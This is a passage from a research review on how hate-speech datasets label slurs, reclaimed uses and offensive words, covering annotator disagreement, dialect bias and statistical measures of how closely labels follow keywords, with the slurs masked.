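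Readers judged reported slurs less offensive than direct ones, so a rule that labels both as equally harmful loses that distinction. A rule that treats every mention as entirely inoffensive would also contradict the ratings. However, readers saw the sentences without any surrounding conversation, and they might react differently to a victim describing abuse than to a stranger repeating gossip.

### Reclaimed slurs and outside listeners

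Reclaimed use seems to be the clearest case of a slur used without contempt. Three Polish experiments in *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska, 2026) suggest that it can still have harmful effects when outsiders overhear it.

In the first experiment, described in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026), 489 heterosexual adults thought they were testing software for cleaning up noisy recordings. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people, and others heard an anti-gay slur. Half of those who heard the slur were told that the recording came from a pride parade, and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech. Compared with listeners who had heard neutral remarks, conservatives and moderates who had heard the "pride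 parade" recordings found the new ones less offensive and expressed less acceptance of gay people. There was no significant effect among liberals. A second experiment with 242 conservatives gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 181 gay participants heard similar recordings. The supposedly reclaimed slurs worsened their mood about as much as ordinary hate speech did, and did not protect them against the hate speech that followed. Software that tracked their facial expressions detected similar levels of negative emotion. The researchers did not find that the recordings increased internalised homophobia or reduced participants' sense of personal power.

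The participants were listening to strangers, and their main reason to think the slur was friendly was the mention of a pride parade, so some may not have believed it was. The experiments also took place in a country where public hostility to gay people is common, and they provide little evidence about friends joking in private. Still, they distinguish a speaker's contempt from the effect on listeners, and a harmful label might record either. A reclaimed slur may express no contempt and yet upset people who overhear it. A rule about contempt would leave it unlabelled, while a rule about likely effects on listeners might include it, along with news reports and history lessons that upset people in a similar way.

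### Taboo is not the same as offensive

A label rule based on words also requires people to agree on which words are bad. For *Taboo language across the globe*, Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked 1,046 people in 17 countries, speaking 13 languages, to write down every taboo word they could think of. Other volunteers saw these words in sets of six, mixed with ordinary words, and picked the most and least offensive in each set. In a separate task, volunteers picked the most and least taboo words. A word counted as "offensive" if the rater personally found it offensive, and as "taboo" if using it is unacceptable in most social situations.

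Sex-related words and slurs were among the worst in most places. Ratings of how taboo and how offensive the words were matched only partly. Their average correlation among the taboo words was 0.71, which suggests that one rating accounts for about half of the variation in the other. English words such as "sex" were taboo in some situations without being very offensive. If words offended people only because they were prohibited, we would expect the ratings to match more closely, although these ratings cover single words and not how people use them.

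Countries that share a language also differed. Raters in all five English-speaking samples found one anti-Black slur extremely offensive, but those in Britain considered it less taboo than the others did. A slur for disabled people was rated more offensive but less taboo in the United States than in Canada or Australia. The overall rankings were still fairly similar, with correlations above 0.70 for offensiveness between every pair of English-speaking countries. Sulpizio and colleagues recommend that anyone using their data for moderation choose words separately for each language community. They add that a low rating doesn't excuse using a word, partly because people who volunteer for such a study may be less bothered by bad language than most.

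### Telling annotators not to judge by the word

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes offensive wording from hate speech in its labelling rules. It defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. The definition deliberately excludes other offensive language, such as some African Americans' everyday use of a reclaimed slur, quotations from rap lyrics, and teenagers' use of homophobic slurs while playing video games.

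At least three annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The researchers instructed them to consider context and warned that even a very offensive word did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Every tweet had been found by searching for words in Hatebase, so a rule based only on those words would have labelled all of them hateful, which the annotators did not do.

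| Label | Chosen by a majority | Chosen by every annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive only | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Annotators also agreed least on the hateful label. They were unanimous on only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority called hateful, compared with about 70% of those in each of the other classes. The company that supplied the annotators reported 92% agreement overall, which doesn't show this difference.

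The warning did not stop annotators from reacting to individual words. A majority labelled as hateful a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting a sports team with a racist name, and another that called curiosity a "b***h". Davidson and colleagues think the annotators skimmed these tweets. The researchers also noticed that annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. The written definition doesn't make that distinction, so the annotators seem to have applied their own ranking of slurs.

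A simple classifier that the team trained on these labels showed some of the same patterns. It was most confident about tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs, and it missed hateful tweets that contained no slur or swear word. It found 61% of the tweets labelled hateful, and only 44% of the tweets it classified as hateful had that label.

Caselli and colleagues relabelled OLID to create AbuseEval, judging whether each tweet was abusive instead of offensive. About 21% of the tweets were labelled abusive, compared with 33% labelled offensive under OLID's original rules. A personal insult such as "you lazy idiot" would count as abusive in AbuseEval, but under Davidson's rules it would be only offensive because it doesn't attack a group.

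### Sorting the uses of a slur

In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected Reddit comments that each contained one of three slurs, for gay men, Black people or transgender people, and asked annotators how the writer was using it. Three of their four categories come from Hom, and they added a fourth for harmless words with the same spelling. The comments in the table are theirs, with the slurs masked and the wording shortened.

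| Use of the slur | Example | Comments | Share | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory: conveys contempt | "he's an ugly [slur]" | 20,531 | 52% | 9% |
| Reclaimed: the targeted group uses it without contempt | "get in [slur] Formation everyone" | 553 | 1% | 68% |
| Other non-derogatory use | "[slur] is a slur please don't use it" | 16,729 | 42% | 35% |
| Another meaning | "why not have a [slur] tattoo?" (about car transmissions) | 1,998 | 5% | 32% |

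The third category covers quotations, discussions of the word, objections to it, sarcasm and memories of being called it. Kurrek and colleagues say that the slur keeps its derogatory force in these uses but loses it when reclaimed. Their rules are therefore consistent with much of what Stojnić and Lepore say about the sting of a quoted slur, but a comment needs more than that sting to be labelled derogatory. Some jokes and self-criticism do get that label, including a comment whose writer says he looks like a "f****t", because contempt for the group can remain even when the writer insults only himself.

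Kurrek and colleagues wanted enough examples of each use, so they chose comments from forums that support the targeted groups as well as from hostile and general ones. The 52% is therefore not an estimate for Reddit as a whole. The share also varied by word, with about 59% of comments containing the slurs for gay and transgender people labeled derogatory, compared with 38% of those containing the slur for Black people.

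The researchers paired twenty trained annotators so that the two members of each pair differed as much as possible in ethnicity, gender and sexuality. The pairs agreed on 78% of comments, and the researchers settled the rest. Reclaimed uses caused by far the most trouble, probably because annotators saw the comment but not the writer's history. The researchers reread 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where transgender people parody hostile remarks, this time with access to the full threads and the users' histories, and changed 44 of the labels. A parody forum is an unusually hard case, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere, but annotators still need information about the writer to apply a rule that depends on who is speaking.

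At least one moderation tool of the time failed to make this distinction. Kurrek and colleagues gave 100 comments from each category to Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, and it scored reclaimed and other non-derogatory uses about as high as derogatory ones. A comment telling someone that a word is a slur scored 0.953 out of 1. Sabadin and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that newer systems still have trouble with harmless text that resembles harmful text.

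### Toxic only because of its wording

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, ask directly whether the word is all that is wrong with a comment. Their dataset contains Reddit conversations in six languages, and annotators read each comment together with the earlier ones in its thread. They answer a series of questions:

1. Might the comment be toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a person or group?
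2. Is it a reasoned reply that offers another view of the previous comment? If the answers to this and the first question are both "no", stop.
3. Is it toxic only because it uses inappropriate words, such as slurs or name-calling? If so, stop.
4. Does it have a toxic implication? If not, stop. If so, describe it.

A comment that stops at the third question still counts as toxic, but annotators don't analyse it further. Researchers can then separate comments with bad wording from those that convey a harmful idea, which they could not do with a single toxic label.

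The third question assumes that a slur can be mere bad wording, a point on which the philosophers disagree. If Hom is right, calling someone by a slur always makes a contemptuous claim about the group, so the comment has a toxic implication and the answer must be "no". The theories based on presupposition and implicature lead to the same answer. Only a deflationary theory, such as the prohibition theory, easily explains how a slur aimed at someone could be toxic yet imply nothing.

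Annotators found the question difficult. Schouten and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa averaged 0.41 across languages, ranging from 0.20 in Arabic to 0.57 in Dutch. In English it was 0.29, even though the annotators were experts. Each language's figure is based on few comments, from 29 in Dutch to 114 in Spanish, because the researchers counted only comments where annotators had agreed on the first two questions.

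OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older language model, labeled the 125,000 comments in the training set. On the third question in English, it scored 0.87 out of a perfect 1 against the majority answers of human annotators. Guessing in proportion to how common each answer is would score 0.83. A model trained on those labels would therefore learn only a little about the difference between bad wording and a bad idea.

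### One comment under three sets of rules

Kurrek's dataset includes the short comment "lol don't be a f****t". It contains a slur, has a joking tone and gives no sign of who wrote it.

Under Davidson's rules, an annotator would probably choose "offensive but not hate speech". The comment resembles the teenage gaming talk that the researchers gave as an example of what their definition excludes. An annotator who thinks the writer means to insult gay men could still choose "hate speech", and Davidson's annotators tended to treat this slur as hateful.

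Kurrek and colleagues list the comment as an example of derogatory use. The writer may not think the other person is gay, but the joke works only if being gay is something to avoid. It therefore shows contempt for gay people as a group, whatever the writer feels about the person addressed.

ToxiREX's annotators would presumably agree that the comment might be toxic and isn't a reasoned reply. At the third question, one annotator might see simple name-calling and stop, while another might see the implication that gay men are inferior and describe it. Both would have labelled the comment toxic, but only the second would have recorded an attack on gay men.

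None of these annotators has misread the comment. Suppose a researcher merges the three datasets and counts "hate speech", "derogatory" and "toxic" as harmful, and everything else as harmless. The comment would probably be labelled harmless if it came from Davidson's dataset and harmful if it came from either of the others. A model trained on the merged data would therefore get opposite labels for the same slur in the same sentence.

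### Agreeing on the words but not on the label

Disagreements of this kind also occur within a single dataset. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

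Muhumuza and colleagues looked more closely at 950 disputed posts in the test set. In 545 of these, at least one annotator chose "normal", so the annotators disagreed about whether the post was harmful at all. In the other 405 (42.6%), every annotator chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they disagreed only about how serious the harm was. The researchers see this second kind of disagreement as the main division in the data, though it was less common.

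Annotators disagreed most often on posts with a majority label of "offensive" (67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hateful posts and 35.5% for normal ones). Some of this disagreement is expected because "offensive" is the middle category, so annotators who reject it can choose either a milder or a harsher label.

The words annotators highlighted help explain why they split between hateful and offensive. For each pair of annotators, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted, so a score of 1 means they highlighted exactly the same words and 0 means they had none in common. Pairs who chose different labels averaged 0.586 and pairs who chose the same label averaged 0.568, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels.

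Careless reading probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the annotators often noticed the same words and disagreed about whether they amounted to hate. But high overlap is weaker evidence of this in a short post with one obvious slur, since almost anyone would highlight it. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers couldn't tell whether the differences came from culture or from personal judgement.

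*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports overall agreement on HateXplain that fits this picture, at 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlighted words. Agreement on labels was much higher, at 0.75, in a Portuguese dataset of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Its annotators only had to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive", which may have made the task easier, and they were also experts.

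A majority vote then removes the dispute from the labels used to train a model. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the majority labels. It matched those labels on 80% of the undisputed test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Some of that gap is to be expected, because when annotators split two to one, even an annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority label only two-thirds of the time.

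The researchers tried two ways of keeping the minority's view. In one, they trained the model on the proportions of votes, so a post could be labelled two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive. This barely changed its accuracy. In the other, the model predicted the answers of 106 individual annotators and averaged them, which lowered accuracy on disputed posts to about 55%. However, when this model was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

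Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed in the label rules, before training. They propose replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5, and predict that annotators would then disagree less about borderline cases. Testing this would require new annotation, because HateXplain's annotators had only three labels.

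## How annotators respond to offensive words

The HateXplain study showed that the words in a post can't fully explain how annotators label it. Researchers have looked for other influences in two ways. In controlled experiments, such as the Italian studies of quoted slurs, they change only one thing and compare the answers. More often, they look for correlations between ratings and the words in the texts or the traits of the annotators. A correlation can't show that a word or a belief caused a label, because texts that contain a particular word also differ in other ways, as do people who hold a particular belief.

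### Telling annotators who probably wrote a tweet

In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%. They suspected that such scores came partly from annotators who didn't recognise the dialect.

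Software estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. In Davidson's dataset, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but almost none with "hate speech" (−0.06). In Founta's dataset, the correlation was 0.35 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". The dialect words linked to these labels included "ass" and a reclaimed slur, so it is hard to separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of offensive words.

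The experiment used 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Annotators answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. One group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group was asked to consider the author's likely race directly. No one was in more than one group, and five people in each group rated each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

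| Annotators saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to them |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and its author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but the other three drops were statistically significant. Since the tweets were the same in every condition, the extra information must have caused the change. The experiment doesn't show how much any one word contributed, because the researchers never varied the words.

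The experiment also doesn't show which answers were right. Some annotators may have realised that a reclaimed slur was friendly. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. About 75% of the annotators were white. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) treats the original labels as mistakes because annotators do not call such tweets abusive once they know the dialect and the author's race. That overstates the result, since 30% of the answers were still "yes", and the sample included tweets that earlier annotators had labelled hateful. Sabadin and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the experiment that part of the problem lies in annotation.

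A classifier can learn this pattern from the labels. Sap and colleagues trained one on Davidson's data and tested it on tweets left out of training. It labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the variety more typical of white users. But it labeled 8% of the offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1% of those in African American English.

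### Swearing, racism and annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked whether annotators' beliefs predict what they find offensive. They recruited 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts contained swearing but no insult, such as a complaint that mosquito bites "f***ing hurt". Five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swear words or slurs, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

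People who scored higher on traditionalism, the belief in following established norms and respecting one's elders, found the swearing more offensive (r = 0.25). So did conservatives (r = 0.17) and people who believe there is one correct way to use English (r = 0.11). These correlations are weak. Even traditionalism, the strongest of the three, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

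Beliefs were more closely linked to ratings of the prejudiced posts. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (r = −0.51), and so did more conservative annotators (r = −0.37). The average rating was 3.85 out of 5 among Black annotators and 3.59 among white annotators.

The researchers kept slurs out of these 15 posts because a slur can be both vulgar and racist. Suppose a conservative annotator is more bothered than average by vulgarity and less bothered than average by anti-Black remarks. On a post with a racist slur, the two tendencies might offset each other and produce an average rating. Keeping the swearing and the racism in separate posts let the researchers see both tendencies.

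The results suggest that the choice of annotators affects how much labels depend on offensive words. More conservative annotators tended to rate harmless swearing higher and implicit hate lower. A dataset labelled mostly by such annotators would probably have more false positives among texts with swear words and more false negatives among texts without swear words. But five posts of each kind are too few to estimate the size of this effect, and all the participants lived in the United States.

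In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, some of which contained slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Annotators who were more conservative gave significantly higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur. Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators may regard any mention of race as racist. They had also expected white annotators to rate posts in the dialect as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no difference by race in either study.

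### The same word, different annotators

Sap and colleagues tested particular traits and kinds of text. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) covers a much wider range, using four English datasets that keep each annotator's answers. Maurer and colleagues counted the words in each text that appear in HurtLex, Hatebase and two other lists of abusive language, and measured hundreds of other features, such as sentence structure. They then built statistical models to predict each rating from these features, the annotator's traits and combinations of the two. The models accounted for the tendency of some annotators to give higher ratings in general and of some texts to receive them. They also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero, so that only the clearer ones remained.

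In two of the datasets, offensive words predicted higher ratings, and no annotator trait did so by itself. In one of these, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, the number of hateful words in a comment made little difference to younger annotators' ratings but more to older annotators' ratings. Words for moral failings were associated with lower ratings, and Maurer and colleagues attribute this to comments that are ironic or make moral objections. An earlier analysis of the same dataset had found differences between demographic groups, which may have disappeared because the new model accounted for individual annotators' habits.

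The second was the Measuring Hate Speech dataset from the University of California, Berkeley. Ethnic slurs and words for female genitalia were among the features that predicted its ratings.

The other two datasets gave different results. In an international one, no feature of the text predicted ratings by itself, but about 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between a kind of offensive word and an annotator trait. For example, women may have given higher ratings to texts with words about prostitution. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were annotators' opinions of the comment, such as whether it should be removed. These opinions explain little about the ratings, since someone who wants a comment removed will probably also rate it as toxic.

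Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the international dataset's annotators into two equal groups with similar backgrounds and analysed each group's ratings separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both groups. A team that hires a second group of annotators with the same mix of ages, genders and countries can therefore expect some new patterns.

For the dataset in *Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025), 48 annotators judged whether a particular word was hateful in a given sentence, with three people judging each of about 4,000 sentences. One annotator called "napoleon" hateful in a sentence about a woman attacking "her napoleon", a kind of pastry. The same annotator did not consider "shrink", used for a psychotherapist, hateful, but another annotator did.

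Hoeken and colleagues then asked what predicts whether an annotator will disagree with the majority. They used Cramér's V, a statistic that ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). It was 0.07 for the aspect of a person that the word describes, such as ethnicity or profession, 0.14 for the annotator's identity, and 0.29 for the two combined. They conclude that disagreement depends on who is judging which kind of word. Part of the increase is probably a statistical artefact, because dividing the same answers into hundreds of small groups raises Cramér's V even when the variables are unrelated.

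Annotators can also differ in how they respond to neutral words for groups. *VARIATIONIST* (Ramponi, Casula and Menini, 2024), which introduces a tool for exploring text data, reports that in the Berkeley dataset the word "gay" was more characteristic of posts labelled hateful by straight annotators than of those labelled hateful by gay, bisexual or other annotators. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that straight annotators may sometimes use the word as a shortcut when labelling, while the others notice more nuance in its use. Similarly, a reclaimed slur had a weaker link to the hateful label among Black annotators than among most others.

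But only about four people rated each post in that dataset, so straight and gay annotators mostly judged different posts. The same pattern would appear if everyone applied the same standard but straight annotators happened to receive more hostile posts about gay people. To rule this out, researchers would need to give both groups the same posts and change only the word.

Two groups of annotators can give the same average rating and still react to different words, so comparing averages isn't enough to rule out differences between them. In an analysis of 44,813 ratings from the Berkeley data, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports nearly identical average hate scores from white and non-white annotators, 0.07 and 0.03 on a scale where scores typically varied by more than two points. *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (Yang, 2024) found that labels on comments containing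 a slur for Black people differed with the annotator's race and gender, but its method could not show which group was stricter.

Yang also compared the annotators with a classifier. Among comments with this slur on which the two disagreed, swear words were typical of those that only the annotators called hateful. The swearing may have swayed the annotators, but many of the comments the classifier missed were short and plainly toxic, so the annotators may have been right.

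Annotators' opinions of the group a post mentions can also affect how they label it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues), 857 Americans rated how friendly and intelligent a typical member of each of eight groups was, then labelled 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point out of eight that they gave a group for intelligence, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other annotators about those posts were about 25% lower. The researchers had chosen posts that divided earlier annotators, so opinions of the group may matter less in clearer cases.

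### When the targets of a slur disagree about it

Outsiders may misjudge reclaimed slurs, and one solution is to ask the people the slurs target. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those people agree with each other. It uses 100 posts for each of three words: a slur for Black people, a slur for gay men, and "b***h". The posts came from X and existing datasets, and a toxicity classifier rated some as highly toxic and some as harmless.

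Each annotator chose a word that had been used against a group they belonged to. Six people judged posts containing the slur for Black people, six judged posts containing the slur for gay men, and nine judged posts containing "b***h". They did not see the surrounding conversation or any information about the author. The questions about each post's context drew partly on earlier work by Rebecca Dorn and colleagues. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa.

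| Question | Slur for gay men | "B***h" | Slur for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is it directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| If a group member wrote it, what kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Should a moderation system report it if a group member wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should it report it if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

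Agreement was low on every question. The third question asked annotators to choose between camaraderie, pride and neither. They all gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of posts, and that answer was nearly always "neither". When the researchers merged camaraderie and pride into one category of reclaimed use, full agreement rose to between 11% and 13%.

Some disagreements arose because an annotator lacked background knowledge. One annotator read the post "b***hes want a lemonade moment so bad" as a reference to the singer Beyoncé and another read it as nonsense, and they chose opposite labels for its context. Other differences were personal. In an interview, a transgender annotator said they did not reclaim the slur for gay men because they thought it belonged to gay men who are not transgender. Another annotator distinguished between two forms of the slur for Black people, one usually hostile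 and the other more often reclaimed.

The last two questions in the table are a controlled comparison because each annotator judged the same post with two imagined authors. For the slurs against Black people and gay men, annotators were generally less likely to want a post reported if its author belonged to the group the slur targets. The difference was less clear for "b***h", which people of all genders now use in many settings. When annotators considered a use derogatory, the author's identity made little difference. Asking both questions about the same post may have encouraged annotators to give different answers, but the result agrees with the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues.

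For each post, Chance and colleagues then measured the gap between the share of annotators who wanted it reported and Perspective's "identity attack" score, which runs from 0 to 1. For posts with the slur for Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective gave all these posts at least 0.40, so it scored them roughly as annotators would if none of the authors were Black.

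The other two words did not fit this pattern. For the slur for gay men, the average gap was about 0.3 with either author. For "b***h", it was slightly smaller with a female author (0.18) than with an outsider (0.22). Perspective's scores also depended on more than the presence of a slur. It gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 "f**s", British slang for cigarettes, but a low score to a post telling someone to shut up and calling them a name based on the same slur.

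If one of six annotators changes their mind, the share who want a post reported changes by 17 percentage points. Chance and colleagues recruited all 21 annotators through networks for people working in AI, and say they were not trying to represent whole communities. Their analysis of which features made the author matter found no statistically significant effects. They didn't train the annotators, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from different experiences and how much from short posts and difficult questions. Even so, the study shows that members of the targeted group don't always agree.

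### Missing a target or a hateful meaning

Annotators can also overlook harm because they don't know a word. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, looked for signs of this in the Jigsaw comments, whose annotators had tagged any social groups mentioned in a comment. The researchers took 18,948 comments that most annotators had not tagged as being about gender or sexual orientation and searched them for terms from a database of more than 14,000 concepts on those subjects, including over 200 slang terms.

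About 3% of the comments, 575 in total, seemed to concern gender or sexual orientation after all. One called some people "Nazi pansies". None of its four annotators had tagged it, although "pansy" is an old slur for gay men. Another mentioned "gender dysphoria", the distress that many transgender people experience, and none of its ten annotators connected it with LGBT people.

An annotator could call the "pansies" comment toxic without knowing which group the word insults, so the 3% doesn't measure missed toxicity. The count also depends on automatic matching, which makes mistakes. The software matched "hon" in "Most liberals are white hon" because the word can be a slur for transgender women, but here it could just be short for "honey". But Reyero Lobo and colleagues think a better search might find more missed targets.

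An experiment on domain-specific hateful terms had a more encouraging result. In *Linguistic Patterns for Code Word Resilient Hate Speech Identification*, Calderón, Balani and colleagues (2021) asked around 50 people to rate how likely posts containing any of ten words were to be hate speech. Some of the words have a hateful meaning in extremist communities, such as "skypes" for Jews and "googles" for Black people. The researchers included a well-known slur and the word "water" for comparison. The raters were not told the hidden meanings. The posts came from an extremist community, general Twitter traffic and a search for hateful words.

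The raters' answers matched the correct ones well, with F1 scores for hate speech of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.75 in the three sets. Each score is based on only ten decisions, because the researchers combined the ratings for each word. In the extremist set, the raters identified all seven hateful words and wrongly marked one other word as hateful. They were less sure about individual words, and only 30% of them chose the most common rating for "skypes".

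The rest of the sentence often showed what an unfamiliar term meant. A reader who has never seen "googles" used as a slur can still guess that something is wrong with a post blaming "googles" for killing a police officer. A bland remark that there are "too many skypes" in a town would offer much less help. Readers are therefore most likely to miss the harm when a term they don't know is the only sign of it.

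### Choosing and briefing annotators

The simplest change is to give annotators more information about a post's author. Annotators in the 2019 experiment applied fewer offensive labels when they had this information, and people in Chance's study changed their answers when they imagined a different author. But researchers often don't know who wrote a post. Sap and colleagues had to estimate dialect with software, and a wrong estimate would mislead annotators. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that information about dialect or race can also reinforce annotators' prejudices. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation because doing so would support surveillance.

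Showing annotators the surrounding conversation avoids that problem, but its effects are mixed. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,822 items about eight groups, rated by 828 Americans. Three people from the group concerned and three outsiders judged whether each item would be toxic to that group. When Suvarna and colleagues added comments before and after a post, the two sets of raters disagreed less about posts on Black and Asian people but more about posts on the other six groups. The increase came mainly from outsiders missing harm that group members saw. A language model wrote both the posts and the added comments, so real conversations might help more.

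Training annotators does not guarantee better labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* cites a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as abusive than experts did. Rahman and colleagues cite other work in which experts and paid online workers had similar biases. Both findings could be true if experts apply a stricter definition but share the same prejudices. Davidson's written warning about offensive words and ToxiREX's use of experts also had limited success.

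Testing annotators before they start can identify those who haven't understood the rules. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave 1,228 people a short definition of hate speech and three easy test posts, two clearly hateful and one purely informative. They excluded the 371 people (about 30%) who failed, but the results were similar when they repeated their analysis with everyone included, so screening for careless work may do little about bias.

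A glossary would help annotators with domain-specific terms more directly than general training would. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest giving annotators background knowledge about targeted groups as they work. Their "hon" example shows why a glossary should explain a term's possible meanings and leave the decision to the annotator.

Recruiting members of the targeted group changes many labels. In *ModelCitizens*, members and outsiders labeled 27.5% of posts differently. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, but they more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. Some disagreement is expected, because two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. Suvarna and colleagues argue that members' ratings should be treated as correct. Chance and colleagues, two of whom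 also worked on *ModelCitizens*, found that members disagree too much for their labels to provide a single reliable answer. Asking several members with different backgrounds is safer than relying on one, and Maurer and colleagues recommend this for texts with slurs against women.

Researchers can also publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. As the HateXplain study found, this may not improve accuracy, but it lets later users see which posts are disputed and who disputes them. Three labels per text are too few to show how a group is divided, so researchers would also have to pay for more. At the price Rahman and colleagues paid, nine labels would cost about $1.56 per tweet instead of 52 cents for three. A team could save money by collecting three labels for every text and more only for texts with slurs, identity terms or an initial disagreement.

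A dataset can keep all the labels even if they don't all deserve equal weight. The annotators who saw the least racism in the remark about Black doctors tended to score highest on racist beliefs. Their answers are useful for studying disagreement, but a model trained to reproduce the full range of answers would also learn from theirs, so someone still has to decide whose judgement the moderation system should follow.

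## Measuring how closely labels follow words

Anyone with a word list can audit a finished dataset by separating the texts that contain a listed word from those that don't, then counting the harmful labels in each group. These counts give two quantities that are easy to confuse. The listed-word share measures how common the words are, and the *word-label association* measures how strongly a listed word predicts the harmful label. Yin and Zubiaga call them keyword intensity and keyword dependency, and point out that a dataset can be high in one and low in the other.

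The accuracy of the counts depends on the quality of the word list. Franzese and colleagues complain that most lists don't account for a word's harmless senses.

### From four counts to a measure

Yin and Zubiaga searched three datasets for the words on their list of slurs and swear words. The table shows their counts for Founta's tweets, with the "abuse" and "offensive" classes merged into one harmful label. Yin and Zubiaga count spam as harmless.

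| Founta | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word | 26,428 (a) | 5,517 (b) | 31,945 |
| No listed word | 5,687 (c) | 62,364 (d) | 68,051 |

The simplest comparison is between the share of harmful tweets among those with a listed word, a/(a + b) = 83%, and the share among those without one, c/(c + d) = 8%.

The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares. With a listed word, there are 4.8 harmful tweets for every harmless one (a/b). Without one, there are only 0.09 (c/d). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the odds ratio:

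odds ratio = (a × d) / (b × c) = 52.5

A value of 1 would mean that listed words and labels are unrelated.

*Chi-squared* (χ²) measures how far the four counts are from what unrelated words and labels would produce. About 32% of all Founta's tweets are harmful. If words made no difference, 32% of the tweets with a listed word would be harmful too, or about 10,260 tweets instead of 26,428. The formula adds up such gaps over every cell of the table:

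χ² = sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

Chi-squared here is about 55,200, far more than chance would produce. But it also grows with the size of the dataset. Doubling every count would double chi-squared without making the words any better at predicting the labels.

*Cramér's V* removes the effect of size. For a table with two rows, it is:

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of texts. For these four counts, V is 0.74 on its scale from 0 to 1. Yin and Zubiaga calculated chi-squared with abusive and offensive tweets kept apart, which raises V slightly, to 0.76.

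### Why the measures rank the datasets differently

Yin and Zubiaga reported the chi-squared values in the next table, and the other figures are calculated from their published counts. AbuseEval contains the OLID tweets with labels that Caselli and colleagues added.

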